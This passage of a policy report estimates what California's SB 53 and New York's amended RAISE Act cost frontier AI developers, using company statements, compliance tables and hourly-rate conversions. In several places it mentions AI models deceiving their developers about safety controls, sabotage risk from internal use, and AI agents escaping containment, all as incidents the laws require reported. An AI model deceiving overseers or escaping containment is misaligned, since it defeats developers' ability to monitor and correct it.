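| Anthropic | Already does this: safety framework. Acceptable cost: the amended bill as a whole, with doubts about audits, court orders, customer checks, incident deadlines and whistleblower rules | Already does this: all the main duties, with examples only for frameworks and transparency reports | Supported the law; no statement found |
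| OpenAI | Harm: California's growth, innovation and talent. Duplication: federal safety policy | Duplication: the EU code and federal testing. Acceptable cost: large firms in general. Neither statement names the bill | Supported the law; no statement found |
| Google | Harm: AI development and deployment in California | No statement found | No statement found |
| Meta | Harm: testing standards and open models | No statement found | No statement found |
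| Microsoft | Sent a letter; no statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| xAI | No statement found; Musk supported the bill | No statement found | No statement found |

A company may have had a position despite the gaps. Several developers belong to trade groups that opposed the bills, but the groups' letters don't show which members already had a safety framework.

No developer in the table said it already hired an outside auditor of the kind SB 1047 required or already accepted the bill's liability rules. Nearly all the practices that developers said they already followed involve writing and publishing documents, which is also most of what SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require. Their statements are therefore better evidence of the cost of the laws in force than of the cost of the bill Newsom vetoed.

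### The sponsors' claims

Wiener made the broadest claim that SB 53 overlapped with existing commitments. In July 2025, he said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill's requirements would "codify voluntary agreements" by leading developers, and linked to the Seoul commitments. In September, he repeated the claim in *What They Are Saying*, naming Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had committed to test their models and establish safety protocols.

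A law that codifies promises costs companies little only if they have kept them. A developer that promised a safety framework in Seoul and never wrote one would still have to write it. The commitments that Wiener described also cover only part of the bill. It requires developers to report certain cases in which an AI system deceived them about its safety controls, which he called a "world-first requirement" in the September release. If that duty was new, as it presumably was, SB 53 did more than codify existing commitments.

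In New York, Bores made a similar argument in Transformer, writing that the state's cybersecurity rules had "formalized what responsible companies already do" and that RAISE worked in a similar way. The analogy suggests that RAISE would not require many changes at most companies, but no published statement has been found in which he says so.

But Bores also wrote that AI companies had failed to meet their voluntary commitments and were shortening their safety evaluations. He told Transformer that some had released models without public safety cards, and that these failures were his reason for writing the bill. If he was right, RAISE would have required real changes at those companies. His two claims can both be true if the first covers only "responsible" companies, since the law could cost little for companies that kept their promises and more for those that didn't. His claims don't show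 how many companies were in each group.

Sponsors of any such bill want to show that it is both affordable and necessary, but these aims conflict. If every developer already met every duty and would continue to, the law would cost almost nothing but change very little. The more it improves companies' behavior, the more they will have to spend.

Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Gounardes, also argued that developers could comply because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had volunteered to follow similar rules in the EU code. They made this argument in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (New York State Senate, 21 August 2025), where they called the claim that such safeguards were impossible "a lie".

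Ten days earlier, OpenAI had used the same code to argue that it should not have to follow separate state rules. Both arguments imply that a company following the code would have little extra work under a similar state law, but they differ on whether that work is worth requiring. Neither applies to Meta, which had publicly refused to sign the code in July.

### Incentives to call a bill cheap or costly

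Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A company that already pays for safety tests and long reports gains when the state makes its competitors pay for them too. Such a company also has a reason to call the duties cheap, since lawmakers are more likely to pass a cheap bill. Anthropic's claim that "many other" companies already followed the practices is slightly at odds with the expected benefit, because a law that only formalized what rivals did would do little to level the field. The benefit would come from holding rivals to the practices if they lagged behind or might cut back later.

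Critics suspected that large developers wanted regulation to weaken their competitors. Fortune (2024) described the worry that regulation would serve a few large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, at the expense of wider competition. Zvi thought this made little sense for SB 1047, because the bill covered only the most expensive models, and Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. His argument is a good one for 2024, but it doesn't rule out that motive in a company that later changed its position.

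OpenAI's 2026 proposal is the better test. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to more companies. He thought the rules might also be needed for safety. (His company specializes in AI control systems, so it might gain customers from such rules.)

However, SB 53's revenue threshold limits its heavier duties to the largest companies. OpenAI argued in 2026 that federal safety duties should likewise fall on a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not on startups. With startups exempt, the duties would protect established developers mainly from competition by large rivals with weaker safeguards and companies about to cross the threshold.

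OpenAI's motives are also hard to judge because its public positions have changed. It lobbied against SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and The Next Web reports that it supported the law only after Newsom had signed it. When OpenAI welcomed Bores's RAISE Act, a political committee backed by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz was looking to challenge him. Brockman's political spending is not a company statement, but it makes OpenAI's support look less wholehearted.

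Opponents, by contrast, have an incentive to make compliance sound expensive. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta had a motive to publish a large cost estimate for SB 1047 and the internal data to produce one, but they are not known to have done so. Perhaps the most likely reason is that the staff time required was small compared with their budgets, so a figure would not have helped their case. They may also have wanted to keep their safety budgets confidential, or they may have cared most about liability and lost open releases, which were hard to price.

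Statements that work against a company's immediate purpose deserve somewhat more weight. Anthropic listed problems with SB 1047 in the letter where it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI conceded that large firms could absorb compliance costs while it was asking California to accept other rules instead of the state's own. A supporter's claim that it already does what a bill requires is weaker evidence, and so is an opponent's prediction of harm.

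A company's silence about whether it already met the duties is harder to interpret. Before the laws took effect, a company that said it didn't meet a duty would have been admitting that its safety practices were behind its rivals'. Since January 2026, a large developer that said this about a duty in SB 53 might be admitting a violation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may have met most of the duties without saying so, or they may have had gaps they preferred not to disclose.

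## What the laws added to existing practice

The documents that developers published before SB 53 are better evidence of how much the law overlapped with existing practice than their statements about the bill. By September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all had a safety framework, and most published some kind of safety report with a major new model, though not always on time. Their use of outside assessors and their whistleblower policies varied much more. None had to report incidents or risks from using their models internally to a state government.

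In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credited the major developers for their published frameworks but found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

### Safety frameworks

When California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, only three of the six had published a framework: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and Microsoft followed in February 2025, the deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit. xAI published a draft that month, but it applied only to future models. The company missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August.

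In 2024, a legal duty to have a framework would therefore have meant new work for half of these companies, but by the time Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, each had at least a document to start from.

Some developers still had no published framework when the Seoul commitments' deadline passed, including Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that had signed the commitments. Zhipu's revenue was far below $500 million, so SB 53 would not have required it to publish one. Companies without a framework may often be too small for the duty to apply.

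SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to address ten topics but doesn't set a standard for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company with modest practices could therefore comply by describing them accurately. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, praises this approach for leaving room for experimentation.

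Developers probably did most of their new writing on topics that the voluntary frameworks covered briefly. Those frameworks concentrated on which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards a developer would then apply. SB 53 also requires sections on internal governance, incident response and the risks of the developer's own use of its models. The requirement to cover internal use widened the compliance work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

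SB 53 can create work even for a company that already has a detailed framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework rather than relabeling its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a voluntary policy, so it now has two documents to maintain. But SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its legal framework. Keeping the voluntary policy separate lets the company set more ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one.

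SB 53 also changed how developers revise their frameworks. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could still do so under SB 53, but it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This adds little work, although the company may find it uncomfortable to justify the change publicly.

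### Transparency reports

Developers had the most experience with this duty, yet several of them released important models in 2025 without a safety report:

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later | It was an "experimental" release |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
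| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, 42 days later | None found |

SB 53 requires the report before or at the same time as the model's release. Google and xAI wrote reports anyway, so the law would have changed when they had to finish them. The work might have taken the same number of hours, but each company would have had to start it earlier or release the model later.

The explanations would matter less now, because SB 53's computing threshold applies regardless of what a developer calls its model. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4.1 exceeded 10^26 operations, and if it didn't, SB 53 would not have required a report. The law exempts releases to outsiders that are primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A company could use that exemption for a small group of testers, but would have trouble applying it to a model that any customer can use.

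The required content is modest. A smaller frontier developer must provide seven basic items, which would fit on one page. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.

Existing reports varied widely in length. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 was about 120 pages long, while Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six. SB 53 requires only summaries and accepts a system card or model card, so Anthropic could probably have cut most of its card and still complied.

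A short report is cheap only if the developer has already run the tests it summarizes. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for capabilities that could help with biological or cyber attacks. A large developer that had done little testing would have had to do more or publish a summary that showed how little it had done.

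Developers also have some control over how many reports they write, because each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies that update their models equally often could therefore publish different numbers of reports.

### Outside assessment and incident reports

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. Both also gave outside research groups access to some models. Other developers disclosed less about who had tested their models and for how long.

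SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside assessor. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and state how far they were involved with each model. If it used none, it can say so in a sentence. The law may still lead some companies to pay for outside tests, because disclosing that nobody else examined a model could put off customers.

Before 2026, developers chose which incidents to disclose and when. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on criminals and government-backed hackers who misused their models. SB 53 removed that choice only for a narrow set of incidents, which developers must report within 15 days.

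SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to report events that involve death, injury or catastrophe, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer. Developers would probably not have to report most of the misuse they had previously disclosed voluntarily.

The incident report is short, covering only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A duty to investigate would probably cost far more than the report. But a developer already needs good logs to work out whether an event qualifies, so it may bear some of that cost anyway.

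### Whistleblower channels and internal-use summaries

Company practice on whistleblowing could change quickly, as it did at OpenAI. Until May 2024, departing employees risked losing their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and published a policy on raising concerns that October. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the seven companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report that the company was not following its framework.

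SB 53 bans contracts and policies that stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers, and bans retaliation against those who do. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A company with an ethics hotline would already have had most of the technology but might have needed new procedures for monthly updates and for anonymous reports about catastrophic risk.

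Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Protecting fewer people makes this duty cheaper, but the saving is probably small because a company needs the same channel whether 50 employees can use it or 500.

The summaries of risk from internal use had the least precedent. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, but system cards typically come out only at release. Some frameworks mentioned internal use before 2026, and in October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. No developer is known to have sent a government such summaries every quarter.

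The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't specify how often a developer must assess this risk, although the framework has to explain how the company assesses and manages it. For a company that already reviews the risk regularly, the new work is a summary and a legal check four times a year. A company that had never assessed the risk would first have to build a process for doing so, which would take far more time.

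### The difference between a habit and a legal duty

A developer that already does everything a law requires can still face new costs when the law takes effect. Before the law, a developer that published a system card for every model could publish late, leave out an awkward result or correct a careless sentence without legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

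The exemption gives companies a reason to keep records. If a developer states in a system card that a model can't substantially help someone build a biological weapon, it will want a file of the tests behind that conclusion. A lawyer may also want to read the card before publication. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

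In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards at that level in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

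Before SB 53, a disagreement over a sentence in a voluntary policy would have caused OpenAI some embarrassment. Under the law it could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, so lawyers have to take it seriously even if no case follows. The easiest way for developers to avoid such disputes is to make their frameworks either more precise or vaguer, and only making them more precise would be good for safety.

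### The first year under SB 53

California based SB 53 on an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called "trust but verify". Under this approach, developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state gets ways to check their claims. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a report on the approach, with Scott Singer as lead writer.

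*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes several questions as still open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort information about incidents. All of these affect costs. For example, a developer that doesn't know how much detail the state expects can't be sure that its framework is finished, so the first year's spending may be a poor guide to later years. The report's writers had good access to well-informed people, but one has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, which gives them ties to the institutions they were assessing.

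In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Rinehart, who warned in 2025 about the cost of RAISE, writes for the same institute. The two views are compatible, because Rinehart was criticizing a draft with audits and much higher penalties. Bailey's position suggests that the narrower laws have support among people who are usually skeptical of regulation.

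Developers post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, so anyone could count them and compare them with the law's requirements. No official count appears to have been published.

Developers can confidentially submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), but the state can share them with lawmakers and the governor. Cal OES will start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027, so there is no public count of the incidents reported in the law's first eleven months.

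An official count of zero could still leave out serious incidents from 2026. At an August event, LawAI, a legal research institute, discussed failures to contain AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed within a few weeks. One was OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, which The Next Web described as outside SB 53's reporting rules. Ziosi and the other writers concluded that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A broader definition of a reportable incident would raise developers' costs because they would have to report more events and review more borderline cases.

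**Enforcement.** No public enforcement action under SB 53 is known. This is weak evidence that developers complied, because the state has no routine way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that favors stronger rules, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits this prediction, since the watchdog relied on documents OpenAI had published.

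**Cost and delay.** No developer is known to have published how many hours or how much money it spent complying with SB 53, or how long the law delayed any launch. The Carnegie report describes "striking advances" in areas such as mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed, which makes a severe slowdown unlikely. Delays of a few days or weeks are still possible, since they would be hard to notice from outside a company.

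### What RAISE adds for a developer that follows SB 53

When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law solves this mostly by copying California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* traces the definition of catastrophic risk and the topics of the framework directly to SB 53.

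| Duty | What SB 53 work already covers | What RAISE adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The same ten topics | Possibly more detail |
| Transparency report | All the required content | Nothing |
| Incident report | The same events and the same four facts | A 72-hour deadline and a second filing |
| Internal-use summary | The same kind of summary | A second filing, and New York's agreement to any schedule other than quarterly |
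| Registration | Nothing | A disclosure statement on names, offices, owners and contacts |
| State charges | Nothing | A share of the oversight office's costs |
| Whistleblower rules | More than New York requires | Nothing |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The report requirements are identical, and the framework requirements differ only in New York's "in detail" wording. A developer would probably write one framework to New York's standard and use it in both states.

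The signed text already did not require a yearly audit or include whistleblower rules, although Cooley lists both among the duties that the March 2026 amendment removed. The amendment therefore did not save developers the cost of either.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, five times as long. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident. New York's begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A security team that reached that reasonable belief on a Friday evening would have until Monday evening to report, even if it was still checking the details.

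New York's shorter reporting deadline adds less cost than it might appear to, because SB 53 already requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To comply, a company needs someone who can recognize a dangerous incident and reach a senior decision-maker at any hour. New York's deadline mainly speeds up the legal review of less urgent incidents. Both laws also let a developer amend its report later, so the first version can be brief.

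Both states require an internal-use summary every three months by default, and Cooley treats the two duties as matching. They differ in how a developer can change the schedule. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule and notify Cal OES in writing, while the New York State Senate's text requires the state's office to agree to any alternative.

Suppose a developer sends California one summary a year, and New York requires four. If each takes 30 hours to prepare, RAISE adds 90 hours a year, because the developer can send one of the four to both states. A company that already reports quarterly would have to do little more than upload the same document again.

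California must take all necessary precautions to protect the summaries and limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", while New York must take reasonable precautions and limit access to authorized staff. New York's office can also pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's corresponding clause covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports instead. Developers may have lawyers read the New York summaries more carefully because the Attorney General, who can sue them, may see the text.

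New York exempts internal-use reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports under section 1421 of the law, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error. Until the state corrects it, a cautious company might put fewer sensitive details in its summaries.

**Registration.** The disclosure statement must list the company's names, offices and owners, along with a main contact and two backups. The 5% ownership rule applies only to privately held companies. A developer with a publicly traded parent lists only owners of 50% or more, so the statement should be simpler for Google or Meta than for a private company with many large investors. New York will publish a list of registered developers, without their contact details.

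Following both SB 53 and the RAISE Act takes little more work than following one, but a single mistake can violate both. A large developer that releases a model without a transparency report could owe up to $2 million across the two states, or up to $4 million if it has violated the RAISE Act before. Duties under the RAISE Act apply in addition to those under other laws, so paying a penalty in California wouldn't cancel the one in New York.

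According to Cooley, RAISE gives the New York office a general power to add duties by regulation, while California's law gives Cal OES no comparable power. For a company that already follows SB 53, this power may be the most uncertain part of RAISE's cost, because a regulation could require a separate document with no California equivalent.

Davis Polk, another law firm, advises developers to reuse the procedures they set up for SB 53. By January 2027, developers will have had a year of practice with those procedures.

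### Clauses that accept equivalent federal rules

Both laws include a way to replace state incident reporting with a federal system. In Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the process has three steps:

1. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with standards that are substantially equivalent to its own, or stricter.
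2. A developer declares that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The state then treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets that standard. A failure to meet it violates state law.

A guidance document can qualify, so the federal standard doesn't have to be legally binding. But once a developer chooses to follow the standard for this purpose, state law effectively makes it binding on that developer.

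The savings would be limited because the clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. A developer would still need its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. New York also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. A developer would avoid preparing separate versions and tracking separate deadlines, but that saves little work if it has few incidents to report. The clauses are also much narrower than the exemption OpenAI requested in 2025.

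The two states might not accept the same federal rule. If a federal agency required reports within ten days, California could reasonably treat that as stricter than its own 15-day limit, but New York would have difficulty treating it as equivalent to its 72-hour limit. A developer might then use the federal report in California and still have to meet New York's deadline.

After the amendment passed, Davis Polk noted that developers had no federal incident-reporting standard to use. The clauses therefore save developers nothing until a federal agency creates a standard and the states designate it.

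### Whether differing state laws multiply costs

Critics of state regulation often argue that companies will have to comply with dozens of incompatible laws. In March 2026, the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favors light regulation, warned that an AI developer could theoretically face "51 different pieces of legislation regulating the same activity". *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a patchwork of state laws had proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. In an episode of the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compared the problem to the many tolls ships had to pay on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

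The toll comparison fits some duties better than others. It fits New York's assessment, which a developer has to pay regardless of what it has spent in other states. If ten states charged similar fees, the developer would pay all ten. Registrations also add up, though each additional form would repeat much of the same information.

A safety framework is different because a developer can write it once and publish it for every state. Suppose complying with the first state's law takes 1,000 hours and each similar law adds 100. Complying in ten states would then take 1,900 hours rather than 10,000. If one of the other nine states required a different kind of document that took 500 hours instead of 100, the total would rise to 2,300. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the amount of work depends much more on how the laws differ than on how many there are.

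A developer can handle most differences between the California and New York laws by meeting the stricter rule. A report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and a detailed framework also satisfies a state that requires less detail. Neither law appears to require anything the other forbids. Cooley concluded that a single compliance approach for both was feasible, as long as developers accounted for the differences.

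Research on state AI laws more generally reaches broadly similar conclusions, with some reservations. In an April 2026 memo, the Institute for Family Studies found that state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 reflected a growing consensus rather than a contradictory patchwork. The memo covers many kinds of AI laws, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several state bills with foreign rules and companies' voluntary frameworks. It describes an imperfect consensus, with governments still disagreeing on scope and important definitions.

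California and New York define a model's training computation in almost the same way. Even a small difference could be expensive, because a developer would have to track two totals and might have to file a report in only one state. A later amendment in either state could make the definitions diverge.

The number of proposed bills also adds to companies' costs, even if most never become law. A company's lawyers have to read bills that might affect it, and its lobbyists may respond to them. Estimates of the cost of complying with SB 53 or RAISE leave this work out, and a federal law that replaced state rules would reduce it. The Free State Foundation argues that the patchwork of state rules burdens startups especially. That may be true of AI laws in general, but the heavier duties in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers.

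A developer preparing for RAISE could spend money on duties that a court or Congress later removes. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that raised the possibility of suing states over their AI laws, and the White House has since urged Congress to override those laws. Most of the money wouldn't be wasted if SB 53 survived, since the same documents serve both laws, but a federal override would probably affect both.

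GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that many frontier developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, a state that copies California adds little, while one that goes further can raise costs nationwide. Illinois has already gone further by requiring independent third-party audits, though developers could meet this requirement by complying with an equivalent federal one if it existed.

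## The estimates on one scale

The published estimates for the three bills range from a few hundred hours of one company's staff time to $24 billion in wages. The table below compares the numerical estimates. For SB 53, the July figures come from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) and the September figures from the analysis for the Assembly floor.

Rows marked A show estimates of what a state would spend each year to run the law, and rows marked B show estimates of one developer's staff time. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, and the unmarked rows can't be compared with any others.

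| Mark | Bill version | Who made it | What it measures | Who bears it | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SB 1047, summer 2024 | Committee staff, as reported by Gillmore | Running the law | Taxpayers, perhaps partly developers through fees | Not reported | Up to $10M a year |
| A | SB 53, July 2025 | Department of Justice | Incident reports and enforcement | Taxpayers | Count of positions, plus consultants | $1.1M, then $2M a year |
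| A | SB 53, September 2025 | Assembly committee staff | Work at Cal OES and two departments | Taxpayers | Rough ranges | Possibly low millions a year |
| | SB 53, both versions | Government Operations Agency | Planning CalCompute | Taxpayers | Agency estimate without a breakdown | $2.5M in total |
| | SB 53, both versions | Assembly committee staff | Court time | Taxpayers | Standard unit cost | About $1,000 an hour; no total |
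| B | RAISE, early 2025 draft | Rinehart | All duties | Developer | Answers from several AI models | 1,070–2,810 hours, then 280–1,600 a year |
| B | RAISE, S. 6953-A | Unsigned document made with Claude | All duties | Developer | One AI model's list of tasks, with the sums corrected | 1,900–2,600 hours, then 800–1,115 a year |
| | SB 1047, August 2024 | Traders in a prediction market | Price of one audit | Developer | Lightly traded bets | 81% chance of a price under $500,000 |
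| | SB 1047, August 2024 | Encina Advisors | Size of an industry and of two tax bases | Nobody, unless companies leave | Employment, funding and tax data | 111,259 jobs; $24.0B in wages; $1.86B in income tax; $27.4B in startup funding; $17.6B in capital gains tax |
| | RAISE and other New York bills, 2025 | American Innovators Network | Jobs lost | Workers | None published | "Thousands" |

Even rows with the same mark are only roughly comparable, because they cover different drafts and the $10 million for SB 1047 is an upper limit.

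The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. A budget committee needs to know how much money to set aside, and a compliance officer needs to know how many people to assign. Encina estimated how much of California's economy the bill might affect. Its $24 billion figure is 12,000 times the Department of Justice's $2 million, but that ratio doesn't measure disagreement about what compliance costs.

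A close match between two such figures would mean just as little. The eight positions at the Department of Justice come to 16,640 hours a year, at 2,080 hours each, and six developers at the top of Rinehart's range would need 16,860 hours. The match is a coincidence, since the state's staff would be reading reports and bringing cases in California while the developers' staff wrote safety frameworks for New York.

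Some of the apparent disagreement over developers' costs also comes from different definitions of cost. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Bores made a similar claim about RAISE in a passage that Rinehart quotes, writing that it "will not require many changes" at the vast majority of AI companies. Both were describing incremental cost, whereas Rinehart's hours are closer to a direct cost. If a developer already did 80% of the work, his 2,810 hours would shrink to 562 new ones, and all three could be right, but they would still have to agree on how much of the work developers already do.

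### From hours to dollars

Converting Rinehart's hours into dollars requires an hourly rate. Rinehart reports that the economists who assessed California's privacy rules used wages of $25.91 for office support, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. Their blended rate of $56.40 is the average of the three, which assumes that each group does a third of the work. They used $91.14 for software developers.

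Rinehart pointed out that many businesses would hire outsiders, who cost more. On a website that collects contract rates from its users, he found rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 an hour for front-end engineers. The table applies several of these rates, along with an assumed $500 an hour for outside counsel, to his first-year range for RAISE.

| Hourly rate | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours | Share of $500M in revenue |
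|---|---|---|---|
| $42.67, compliance officer | $46,000 | $120,000 | 0.01–0.02% |
| $100.61, lawyer | $108,000 | $283,000 | 0.02–0.06% |
| $148, cybersecurity consultant | $158,000 | $416,000 | 0.03–0.08% |
| $395, contract engineer | $423,000 | $1.11M | 0.08–0.22% |
| $500, outside counsel (assumed) | $535,000 | $1.41M | 0.11–0.28% |

The highest figure is about 31 times the lowest. The hourly rate accounts for a factor of almost 12, and the number of hours for a factor of 2.6. Who does the work therefore affects the estimate more than the AI models' wide disagreement about hours, which Rinehart emphasized. For later years, the estimates range from about $12,000 (280 hours at the lowest rate) to $800,000 (1,600 hours at the highest).

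The official wages are probably too low for a frontier developer. They leave out benefits and overhead, and they are averages for whole occupations. Workers in the industry code that Encina Advisors used earned an average of $215,968 in 2023, or about $104 an hour, and that code covers many fields besides AI. Even the Department of Justice expected to spend about $120 an hour on its eight positions, including consultants.

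Senior technical staff at a frontier developer could cost several times as much. Assuming $1 million a year in pay and overhead, one of them costs about $480 an hour, so the $500 row also applies to a developer that gives the work to its best-paid researchers. Few companies would have these researchers fill in a disclosure statement, but they might well need them to write the risk assessments.

### Revenue and training costs

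The percentages in the table are based on $500 million in revenue because a company with less wouldn't have the heavier duties. Larger companies would spend a smaller share of their revenue. For example, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.014% of it on the most expensive version of the paperwork.

The $1.41 million can also be compared with training costs. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the threshold in RAISE as passed, which covered developers with $100 million in computing costs. The estimate is 1.4% of that amount. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the companies covered by the bill were spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training. At $1 billion, the share would be 0.14%. The group had a reason to stress how rich these companies were, but its claim is plausible for models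 this large.

Training costs are a slippery denominator because developers can count them in different ways. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, discuss the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which had a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That budget left out the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. Set against $6 million, the same $1.41 million in paperwork would be 23%, which would look crushing. (This illustrates the accounting; neither state's law need have applied to that model.)

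Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything a developer spends on the technical work behind a model, including data preparation and training runs not strictly needed for the final product. They would leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety tests never push a model over a legal threshold. Their count also excludes staff. A developer's full spending on a model would therefore be higher still, and the compliance share lower. Revenue is the safer measure, since companies already record it and both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use it to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

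### One developer in three cases

The conversions so far are direct costs. The incremental cost is estimated here for a hypothetical developer with $500 million in revenue, right at the threshold, in its first year under a law like the amended RAISE Act. All three cases assume that the full set of duties takes 2,000 hours, close to the middle of Rinehart's range. This figure is a placeholder, because his range is for an older draft and nobody has published an estimate for the amended version.

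The **share not already done** is 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on the case. A value of 1 means the company is starting from nothing, which is probably no longer true of any of the best-known developers.

**Audit.** Neither law requires an audit, so the low and middle cases include none. Some developers may pay for outside assessments anyway. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) advises companies to use them "where appropriate" to make their frameworks easier to defend. The high case includes a $500,000 audit, as if New York had passed Gounardes's bill on outside verifiers. The amount comes from the prediction market on SB 1047 and is little better than a guess. At $500 an hour, that would pay for five auditors working full time for five weeks.

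**New York fee.** Large frontier developers must pay "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law's obligations, according to the New York State Senate's text. This appears to cover most or all of what DIGIT spends on the law, not just the cost of keeping a register. The cases assume yearly budgets of $1.2 million, $3 million and $12 million, split equally among six developers. Even the highest is below the "tens of millions" that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected for California's proposed AI commission, which would have much more to do.

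| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours for all duties | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hourly rate | $100 | $200 | $500 |
| Share not already done | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
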